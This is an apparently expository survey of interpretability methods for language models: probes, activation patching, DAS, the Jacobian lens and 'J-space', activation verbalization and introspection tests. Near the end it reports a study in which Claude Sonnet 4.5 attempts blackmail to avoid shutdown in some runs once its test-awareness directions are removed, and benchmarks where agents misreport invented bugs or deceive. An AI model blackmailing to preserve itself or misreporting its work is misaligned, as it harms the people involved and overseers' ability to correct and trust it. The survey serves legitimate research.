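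In one test, researchers used two images, one with a square and a rectangle and the other with only the square. They copied the activation of the square's token from the two-object image into the one-object image. Although the square looks the same in both images, doing this in the middle layers changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. The square's token evidently contained information about the rest of the image.

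| Site | Linear probe for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | Weak | Changes the answer |
| Object tokens, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token, middle layers | About 90% or better | None |
| CLS token, final layers | High, since the classifier reads the count here | Changes the answer |

The second and third rows are both cases of decoding without use, but the CLS result is more informative. The architecture guarantees that object tokens have no effect at the very end of the network, because nothing can move information from them to CLS after the last attention block. Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation for the CLS result is that attention is still writing the count from the object tokens into CLS, which would overwrite the patch. If so, the count in CLS isn't sufficient to determine the answer at that depth, but later layers may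 still use it.

The first row is weaker evidence that later layers use information probes can't decode. The probes were linear, and each had about 750 training images for activations of 768 numbers, so a better probe might have found the count. Patching also doesn't identify what information the tokens carry. When Huang and Chang patched the rectangle's tokens from an image with three objects into an image containing only that rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The middle layers may be using a partial tally or some other intermediate signal that a probe for the total can't be expected to detect. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, but only in one network.

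Readable directions can also differ in their effects on behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text. For each model, they subtracted the average representation of visual input from the average representation of text and scaled the result to length 1. They then ablated this direction while the model answered questions without images.

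In Chameleon-7B, ablating the direction at layer 5 reduced accuracy on following navigation instructions by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on Boolean expressions rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions matched this selective effect. In LLaMA-7B, the matched text-only model, ablating the same direction changed navigation accuracy by only 2.0 points. In Chameleon, the layer where a probe decodes the direction best is also the layer where ablating it does the most selective damage.

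In BAGEL, a model with separate paths for understanding images and generating them, a probe's accuracy on a direction did not show whether spatial tasks selectively depended on it. Removing half of the component along the generation path's direction hurt spatial tasks 16.8 points more than control tasks. A probe using only the understanding path's direction was 73% accurate, well above random directions, but ablating that direction hurt control tasks more than spatial tasks, by 10.9 points in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison and 7.3 in another.

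The model depends on a subspace of the understanding path, though not for spatial reasoning in particular. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions from that path instead of one, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on controls. The generation path's direction isn't purely spatial either, because ablating it cut accuracy by 53.6 points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

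Chameleon also shows that a direction can be necessary for a behavior without giving reliable control over it. Removing the direction severely impairs navigation, but adding a constant amount of it to every token gave no reliable improvement. Zhang and colleagues think the information lies in how the component varies from token to token, which a constant can't supply. They say their interventions test necessity and don't reveal the whole computation.

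### When the probe is at fault

If pushing an activation along a probe's direction has no effect, the network may still use the variable. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that the cause may be how the probe was fitted.

They compare ordinary least-squares regression, which minimises only the prediction error, with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of size λ on large weights. Take the directions along which the activations vary independently in the data (the principal components). On each one, the probe's weight is

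w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activation's component along that direction and the target, σ² is the variance of that component, and n is the number of examples. Ordinary regression sets λ to 0, and dividing by a tiny variance can then produce an enormous weight.

For example, suppose one direction has variance 4 and covariance 2 with the label, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001, a covariance small enough that it could easily be noise. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction. Ridge regression with λ/n = 0.1 gives them weights of 0.49 and 0.01, so the probe points along the first direction instead, but its predictions barely change.

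Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and on Llama-2-7B. In the small transformer, they could compute the correct output after any intervention. In Llama, the variable was a person's year of birth. They swapped the component along the probe's direction between two people's names and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. They used DAS, which is trained on the intervention itself, as the reference.

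| Model and direction | Error when decoding | Error after intervention | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both models, the probe that decoded best had no causal effect. In Llama, intervening on it left the error unchanged at 13.7. To check whether many weak directions might have a combined effect, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS within the 100 principal components weighted most heavily in Llama's ordinary probe, but it found no effective direction.

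Testing probes on new examples helps catch the problem in Llama, where the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones. But it isn't enough in the small transformer, where the ordinary probe decoded new examples about ten times better than the ridge probe and was still inert.

These results don't show that every regularised probe finds what the network uses. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by testing which value gave the best intervention, so the ridge probe relied partly on causal evidence, and too large a penalty made the Llama intervention worse again. They tested only one large model and only regression probes, whereas most probes in practice are classifiers. A direction with low variance can also still influence the network. In Chameleon, the influential direction at layer 5 accounts for only 0.14% of the activations' size once the mean is removed.

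Even so, earlier failures to control a model along a readable direction, as with Gemma's choices about risk, now look less conclusive.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compares lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders as ways to steer four language models towards simple topics such as coffee or chess. Lenses worked best, and Bhalla and colleagues suspect that probes did worse because they had learned spurious correlations. All of the methods often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. The test favours lenses, because their directions come from the output vocabulary and success means mentioning particular words.

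### Why a direction works in one context and fails in another

Even a well-fitted direction can have very different effects across prompts. Shafran and Geva explain this by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors.

Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses some concept and a 0 for all others. For refusal, the tokens might include "cannot" and "won't". The total probability of the concept is then r·p. Adding a small vector v to the activation h changes the logits by approximately

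u = Jv

where J is the Jacobian from this activation to the logits, in this context. The softmax turns a change in the logits into a change in each token's probability:

Δp_i ≈ p_i(u_i − ū), with ū = Σ p_j u_j

So a token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average, where the average gives likely tokens more weight. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

r·Δp ≈ Σ p_i r_i u_i − (Σ p_i r_i)(Σ p_i u_i) = Cov_p(r, u)

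This is the covariance between r and u across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

r·Δp ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the three factors *capacity*, *responsiveness* and *alignment*. Capacity measures how unevenly the push moves the logits. It is 0 if later layers don't use v or if every logit rises equally. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's total probability before the push. It is highest when P is one half. Alignment measures whether the push raises the logits of the concept's tokens relative to those of other tokens.

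This "alignment" is a third and narrower sense of the word. It doesn't compare two spaces or project an activation into the vocabulary. It is a property of one direction, one concept and one context, and it can change sign from one prompt to the next. (Zhang and colleagues have yet another sense, the match between the direction that makes a feature readable and the direction that has a causal effect.)

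A vocabulary of three colours shows how the factors work. The concept is "green".

| Probabilities of green, blue, red | Change in their logits | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | First-order effect on "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Undefined | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
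| 0.001, 0.6, 0.399 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.001 |

In the third row, the push raises the logit for "green", but "green" becomes less likely because the logit for "blue" rises more. In the last row, a perfectly aligned push has almost no effect because "green" was already so unlikely.

The experiments covered 50 concepts in four models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. A language model generated both texts that expressed each concept and neutral texts. Shafran and Geva used these texts to find concept directions in two ways, by training linear probes and by subtracting the average neutral activation from the average concept activation. They took activations at five depths, from about 20% to 95% of the way through each model.

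Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the activation space. The output was sensitive to a median effective number of between 23 and 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions in the residual stream. Directions found by subtracting averages had 26% more capacity than those found by probes, and 90% more than random ones. This agrees with Emneby and colleagues' finding that probes can put weight on directions with little effect.

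To test responsiveness, the researchers looked at which tokens became more likely after a push that left the text fluent. About 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5%. Random directions gave a similar pattern, so the context seems to limit which tokens gain probability more than the direction does.

They also computed, for each context, the direction that would most promote the concept. In most models, directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2 (identical directions would score 1). A direction computed in one context and used in another achieved at most 40% of the alignment of that context's own direction, and under 10% in early layers. This somewhat supports the concern that averaging over contexts makes the Jacobian lens lose effects that differ between prompts.

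Alignment also varies between positions in one text. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva applied a direction for green at different tokens and measured the effect on the prediction at the end. The final position had the highest capacity but an alignment of 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Applying the direction at the earlier word had 3.2 times as much effect as applying it at the final position.

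The experiment intervened across 16,000 ordinary web texts and compared cases in the top quarter for each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could make the push suppress the concept. For a very small push, this pattern follows mathematically because the effect is the product of the three factors. The experiment also shows that the formula remains useful for pushes of practical size and that all three factors vary enough in real text to matter.

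Shafran and Geva then restricted linear probes to directions with high capacity. These "causal probes" steered 17% to 118% better than ordinary probes, depending on the model, but their median accuracy at detecting concepts was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Much of an ordinary probe's direction therefore helps it detect a concept but has no effect when used for steering.

Like the lenses, the analysis counts only the tokens chosen to express a concept. If a model uses a concept such as tense to choose between words that aren't among those tokens, the analysis will show no effect.

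### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

Backup pathways make used information look unused. Researchers can also mistake unused information for used information. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called one form of this mistake an interpretability illusion.

A two-unit network shows how swapping activations can make a variable affect the output even though the network never uses it. The first unit holds z, but nothing later reads it. The second unit determines the output but is 0 on every natural input, so the network outputs 0 on all of them. Suppose we replace the activation's component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) in a base input where z is −1 with the component from a source input where z is 1. The activation goes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. Because the diagonal direction includes both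 units, the swap lets a difference in the first unit change the second, which never happens in the network's own computation.

Splitting the direction into its two parts exposes the illusion. Swapping only the first unit has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and swapping only the second has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Patching the whole activation also has no effect. Makelov and colleagues made these comparisons for a direction in one MLP of a language model whose task was to work out which person in a sentence received something, and concluded that the direction showed the illusion. The illusion was slightly stronger when they patched 100 dimensions at once.

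Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion, so the test may reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their interventions. The toy case shows that a successful swap doesn't prove that the network uses what was swapped, but it leaves open how often real networks have such dormant pathways, which matters more to anyone relying on DAS.

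DAS can also mislead when the map between the network and the algorithm is too flexible. Liu and Chen cite *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) for the result that sufficiently expressive maps can align any network with any algorithm. Network A, for example, outputs 2x and ignores z. A different algorithm could first compute m = xz, which is positive when x and z have the same sign, and then output 2mz. Its outputs would match A's because z² is always 1, but A never computes m.

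A nonlinear map can turn A's activation (x, z) into (xz, z). If we replace the first coordinate with m′, the value from another input, and map back, the activation becomes (m′z, z) and network A outputs 2m′z, as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the map, not the network, computes m. No rotation can achieve this, because no single direction in A holds xz. As with powerful probes, the result means little unless the researcher states which maps were allowed and why later layers could plausibly read the activation that way.

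Liu and Chen studied a more general problem. Interventions often push activations away from the values that natural inputs produce, which can trigger computation that never happens in ordinary runs. In a normal network, nobody knows which successful interventions depend on such computation, so Liu and Chen deliberately added pathways for it to four language models, from GPT-2 small to models with about 7 billion parameters. They set each added unit to switch on only above the highest value reached on any benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before on those prompts. They then switched the added pathways off to find which interventions had relied on them.

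DAS readily found the planted pathways. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When the pathways produced unusual activity in individual neurons, they supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes on this task. On subject–verb agreement, where DAS made better use of the model's own mechanism, the share of such successes ranged from under 1% to 76%.

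Checking whether the altered activation looks natural doesn't reliably show whether a success relied on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, successes that did were typically closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, so measures of distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance at finding them.

Liu and Chen's own test reruns the intervention while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. For pathways that produced unusual activity in individual neurons, the test distinguished wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models (0.5 is chance).

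In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that such cases are uncommon in practice, while the results with planted pathways support Makelov and colleagues' warning that an optimiser will use such a pathway if one exists. The main exception came when Liu and Chen stopped DAS from using either the direction it would normally choose or the activations' main direction of variation in Qwen2.5-7B. On subject–verb agreement, 49 of the 154 successful interventions then depended on neurons outside their natural range. Liu and Chen call these only candidate cases, because later layers may also have reacted to the test itself.

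The low rates don't rule out unnatural combinations of neurons that each look ordinary. At the threshold used for these counts, the test detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the planted activity was visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when it was not.

On the pronoun task in GPT-2, penalizing unnatural downstream activity during DAS training cut the share of successes that relied on the visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only modestly. But the penalty didn't help much when Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the part of the activation that carried the genuine signal. DAS still succeeded on 17–41% of the pronoun examples, and at least 92% of those successes came from the planted pathways.

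## Access for report: what the model can say

An intervention can show that later layers use a piece of information, but not that the model can put it into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example of this difference in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model continues a passage whose lines are roughly equal in length, it breaks its own lines in about the right place, so it must be tracking the number of characters. When asked how long a line is, it answers "46". Researchers can edit the activations to change the answer to "65", but the same edit doesn't move the line breaks. The model seems to hold the count in two forms and report from only one of them.

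The paper borrows the term access consciousness from the philosopher Ned Block, who introduced it in the 1990s. It refers to information being ready for use in reasoning, action and speech. Block contrasted it with phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for whoever has it. In neuroscience, *global workspace theory* proposes that many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and that information becomes accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read. These ideas are relevant here only because they distinguish information that steers behaviour from information that is also available for report. Neither the term nor the experiments settle whether a language model has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that.

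### What J-space is

Gurnee and colleagues define *J-space* as the set of points formed by adding positive multiples of at most k of the Jacobian lens's token directions, where k is usually no more than 25. Without these limits, a large enough mixture of token directions could usually reproduce any activation, because a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries.

Suppose activations had two entries and the vocabulary had three tokens, whose directions were 120 degrees apart. With k = 1, J-space would be three rays from the origin, although mixtures of the three directions reach every point in the plane.

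The *J-space component* of an activation is the nearest point in J-space, and the non-J-space component is the remainder. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 token directions are typically active above chance. Together they explain at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The paper acknowledges that the choice of k is somewhat arbitrary.

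### Tests of report, control and reasoning

In the simplest test of report, researchers ask the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answers, the lens shows "Soccer". If the researchers replace the activation's component along "Soccer" with an equal one along "Rugby", the model says it was thinking of rugby.

This is close to true by construction, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. To test whether J-space has a special role in report, or whether any representation of rugby would have worked, Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for each concept without the lens. They recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each direction into its J-space component, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They scaled both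 parts to the same size before using them in swaps.

They did the same with questions that require an unstated intermediate step. In the earlier example of the web-spinning animal's legs, swapping "spider" for "ant" along the lens directions changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a further test on 90 questions, they built probes for the intermediate concepts and split each probe in two as well.

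| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five when it names its choice | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of an independent direction | 59% | 61% |
| Non-J-space component | 5% | 28% |
| Non-J-space component, with the relevant J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the non-J-space component had some effect on reasoning, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers kept the component from changing J-space later in the computation.

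Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is good evidence that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8". The timing matters because the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer, and swapping it would then prove little about intermediate steps.

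J-space also responds to instructions. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" was the top lens reading in several layers. When it had to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers. Target concepts appeared most often when the model was told to concentrate on them, less often when it was told to ignore them, and almost never without an instruction. Merely mentioning a concept could bring it into J-space almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so this is weaker evidence of control than it looks. The arithmetic example is more convincing because the prompt doesn't mention nine or seven.

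The workspace idea also predicts that many processes can read the same content. The researchers tested this by making the same swap, such as France for China, on prompts about a country's capital, language or continent. Across four kinds of concept, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens reading, so the model may have been using directions that the lens doesn't capture.

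### What the model does without J-space

In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and then did one of four tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all of them. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, and changed its choice of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The swap had no effect on the other two tasks, which were continuing the passage (the model still did so in Spanish) and spotting a French sentence inserted into it. An intervention is therefore needed to tell whether the model is using what appears in the lens readings. The experiment used eight passages.

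Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active token directions at every position, but kept the direction for any token the model was about to output. Removing them across the widest band of layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. Performance hardly fell on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of the intact Haiku model. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because the written steps held information that J-space would otherwise hold.

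They interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which needs J-space, and automatic processing, which doesn't. But they can't yet predict which tasks will need J-space, and they suggest that one could define automatic processing as processing that doesn't need it. Under that definition, the claim that automatic processing bypasses J-space would be true whatever the experiments found.

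A training experiment provides a more independent test. If a model reasons with the same representations that it reports from, then changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts there. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that expressed ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions. On a benchmark where an agent has invented a software bug and must summarise its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the token directions for ethical words that had become more active after training raised the score to 0.22. On a second benchmark, training reduced deception from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing such directions raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement must have come from something else.

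Gurnee and colleagues claim that a language model has a small set of representations that it can report, partly control, and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of processing that it can't report. They don't claim to have found everything that global workspace theory describes. A transformer has no obvious counterpart to the brain's separate input processors, and information passes through its layers in one direction instead of circulating. The researchers also don't claim that all of a model's reasoning goes through J-space, or that monitoring J-space would catch every harmful plan.

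In one experiment, removing the most active J-space directions made the models describe their own processing in a flatter, more mechanical way. It had the same effect on their descriptions of other people's experiences, such as opening a letter from someone after years of silence. J-space evidently supports a way of writing about experience, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models have experiences themselves.

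### Evidence from other models

Most of these experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public. Some of the simpler results also hold in other models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) asked three models to think of a sport without naming it. One described a boot striking a "sphere", and the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54 at a middle layer, where the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word weakly throughout. These selected examples illustrate the effect but don't measure how common it is.

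*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tested whether lens directions promote their own words in 19 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. At about half depth, adding a word's direction made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tested in 18 of the models. In Qwen3-8B, the exception, it did so for only 52% of words at that depth but for 98.7% nearer the output. This confirms that the directions do what their construction predicts, but it doesn't test whether the models use them for reasoning. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found different J-space geometry in the early and late layers of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, which fits the idea that J-space's role changes with depth.

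However, one experiment in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a plausible lens reading, taken at the right moment, can have nothing to do with the model's decision. The model accepted a claim at a rate of 0.467. Swapping the J-space component of its activations left the rate between 0.450 and 0.467, whether that component used 5 token directions or 200. Swapping the rest reduced it to zero. A random change of the same size outside J-space reduced it only to 0.350, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result. The lens reading at the relevant position contained words such as "but" and "incorrectly", yet the information that decided the outcome was outside J-space. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues, who expect many computations to bypass J-space.

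A lens reading also lists concepts without showing how they relate. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could come from a story in which a dog bites a man or one in which a man bites a dog. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) set out to test whether J-space records which concept fills which role in Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma-3 models. During calibration, the study's swaps changed the probability of the alternative answer by at most 0.0048, short of the required 0.05, so it had to use swaps at full strength. Swaps that work in Claude may not work as well in every model or for every kind of content.

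This result is also in some tension with the experiment from *One mechanism for many mental spaces* in which Qwen2.5-3B appeared to keep the colour it used for reporting separate from the one it used for reasoning. If reporting and reasoning always used the same representations, changing one colour would change both outputs. The models and tasks are too different for either result to refute the other.

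### When the answer is wrong but the activations hold the right one

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) gives a way to measure factual knowledge that a model holds but doesn't express. For each question, the method scores a set of correct and incorrect answers. The model's knowledge is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Scores from the model's output probabilities measure its external knowledge, and scores from a probe on its activations measure its internal knowledge. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal knowledge exceeds external knowledge.

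In three open models, internal knowledge was on average 40% greater than external knowledge in relative terms. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe judges an answer that the model has just read, which is more like recognising a name than recalling it. Someone who cannot recall a name may still recognise it immediately, so they have not completely forgotten it.

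Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied a related failure in Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch on equal amounts of Italian and English text, plus some code. For each of 25 facts, they wrote five prompts containing the same falsehood. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model repeated the falsehood for between one and four of the facts. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, such as where to see Raphael's Mona Lisa, the model went along with it for 18 of the 25.

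The model can't have lost the facts between prompts, so a wrong statement is weak evidence that it lacks the information. In the second case, nobody had asked the model who painted the picture. Similarly, Claude's character count was absent from J-space while the model was only breaking lines, and appeared when a question required it. J-space shows what a model is ready to say at a given moment, and a suitable question can add to that.

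Davide and Collovà then applied three readouts to the same 29 errors.

| Readout | What counts as finding the truth | Errors where it did | False alarms on 20 true premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, layers 19–29 | The right name is among the top ten tokens | 25 | Not given |
| Logit lens, layers 19–29 | The right name is among the top ten tokens | 21 | Not given |
| Linear probe, layer 28 | The probe detects a false premise | 14 | 5 |
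| Linear probe, layer 10 | The probe detects a false premise | 18 | 4 |

The difference between the two lenses is not statistically significant (p = 0.125). Their results differed on four errors, all in favour of the Jacobian lens, and four coin tosses will all land the same way one time in eight. The difference also depends on the cutoff. In those four cases, the right name ranked eighth or ninth with the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens, so the logit lens would also have found it with a cutoff of 25. The Jacobian lens did significantly better than the probe at layer 28 (p = 0.013) but not at layer 10 (p = 0.118), where the probe is most accurate.

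The three instruments in the table do not all detect the same thing, so the table should not be read as a ranking. The lenses test for a particular name that the researchers already know. The probe learned from 640 prompts to distinguish true premises from false ones, which it could do without encoding any painter's name. A name can also rank highly even if the model does not encode that it is the right one. In an early layer, the Jacobian lens listed several competing painters for a question about the Mona Lisa. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same thing with lists of animals. After the first few animals, nearly all 80 appeared in the lens readings, including ones the model had not yet processed. To show that Minerva encodes which painter is right, one would want the right name to outrank equally plausible wrong ones.

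Interventions give somewhat better evidence. In the 25 cases where the Jacobian lens had found the truth, Davide and Collovà removed the lens's direction for the false name and had the model answer again. Two people who did not know which intervention had produced each answer judged 11 of the 25 corrected and 3 worse. Removing a random direction corrected none, while removing the logit lens's direction for the false name worked about as well as removing the Jacobian lens's. So the truth, or enough information to reconstruct it, was available once the direction for the false name was removed. But 18 of the 25 cases worded the falsehood in the same way, and the experiment used only one small model.

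Removing the probe's direction corrected nothing, and Davide and Collovà take this as proof that information can be decodable without being usable to control the output. Their conclusion is right in general, as the cases in the previous section show, but this experiment adds little support. There is no obvious reason why removing a direction that separates true premises from false ones would suppress a painter's name. They also removed it from layers 19–29, where the probe's accuracy was about 61%, rather than from layer 10, where it reached 77%.

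One of their checks showed that a lens intervention can block a word while leaving related knowledge in place, which affects how to interpret other lens interventions. On 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, removing the direction for the right name made the name disappear from 99 answers. The model still produced a suitable sentence, in one case saying that an Italian artist named "Italian painter" had painted the Mona Lisa.

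The same could be true of a result about safety tests. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs, and attempted blackmail in none. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that the model's awareness of being tested helped keep it from blackmail. That may be right, but the model writes out its reasoning before acting. If it can no longer write that the scenario is fake, its later reasoning will change whether or not it still believes so.

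### Asking a second model to describe activations

Single words are a crude way to report what an activation contains, so several methods have a language model describe it in sentences. *Patchscopes* inserts an activation from the target model into a describing model as it processes a prompt that asks about the activation. *Latent interpretation tuning* (LIT) trains the describing model to answer questions about a whole layer of the target's activations. The describing model can be a copy of the target.

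*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) examines whether these descriptions contain anything one couldn't learn from the prompt. In the paper, information is *privileged* if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. On a standard benchmark, the describing model receives activations for a subject such as the United States and has to name its currency. A language model given the text "United States" can answer without the activations.

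Li and colleagues compared LIT and Patchscopes with a copy of the same model that received only the input text. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy across six kinds of question was 0.64 with LIT, 0.38 with Patchscopes and 0.64 with text alone. For Ministral 8B, the figures were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. Its accuracy was close to LIT's on most of the questions. A description can therefore be correct because the activations preserve the input and the describing model supplies the rest from its own training.

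To separate the information in the target model from that in the describing model, Li and colleagues invented people and trained only the target on their biographies. In one version, each person's favourite foods, sports and other attributes fitted stereotypes associated with their name, and LIT identified the country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and the describing model's answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than those the target had learned. When both the people and the attributes were entirely made up, LIT and Patchscopes got nothing right.

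They then trained the describing model on a larger set of invented people. Its answers improved whether or not the target model had learned those people's biographies. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT scored 0.24 when the target had learned them and 0.27 when it had not, while Patchscopes scored 0.35 and 0.37. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a method that reads information from the target should score higher when the target has learned that information.

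Patchscopes and LIT are only two methods, and the experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters. Newer methods may do better. Natural-language autoencoders, which *Xeno-Interpretability* describes, turn an activation into text and then try to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. This penalises descriptions that omit much of what the activation contains, but a good paraphrase of the input might also allow a good reconstruction. A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that every statement in the text is true of the target model. The obvious control is still to give the describing model the input text without the activations, as Li and colleagues did, and see how much worse it does.

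Some information may be impossible to describe this way. *Xeno-Interpretability* argues that researchers could locate an internal distinction, manipulate it and measure its effects even if no human concept expresses it. A model asked to describe it would then either give no useful answer or offer the nearest familiar concept, and neither result would show that the distinction was absent.

### When a model describes itself

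A model's reports about itself, like descriptions by a second model, can be correct without being based on the model's internal states. If a model reports that it finds a question difficult, the report may be based on something it detected in its own processing, or on general knowledge that people find such questions difficult. Only the first is introspection. Showing introspection requires evidence that the internal state caused the report, and that the model could not have produced the report from the text or from general knowledge.

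Gurnee and colleagues meet part of this requirement by creating the internal state themselves. They tell the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations, add the lens direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model processes the prompt, and ask what it detects. In most trials, the model names the word, which it must get from its activations because the word isn't in the prompt. The word doesn't appear earlier in the answer, so the added direction isn't simply making the model output it at every opportunity. Disabling the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that best relay J-space content reduced the rate of such reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

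But the experiment shows less about whether the model can detect that anything unusual has happened. The researchers had already written the start of its answer, in which it claims to have detected an implanted thought, so the model only had to supply the word. With nothing implanted, its most likely word was "elephant", which was also prominent in the lens reading of the prompt. The model may have been reporting a concept that was present in its activations, but the claim that the concept had been implanted was false.

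## Several methods on one model: the case of multilingual models

Researchers have used lenses, geometric scores, steering and behavioural tests to test whether a multilingual model "thinks in English" when it reads and writes another language. Their answers conflict, but it is often possible to find out why because several studies ran more than one method on the same models.

### An English detour in Llama-2

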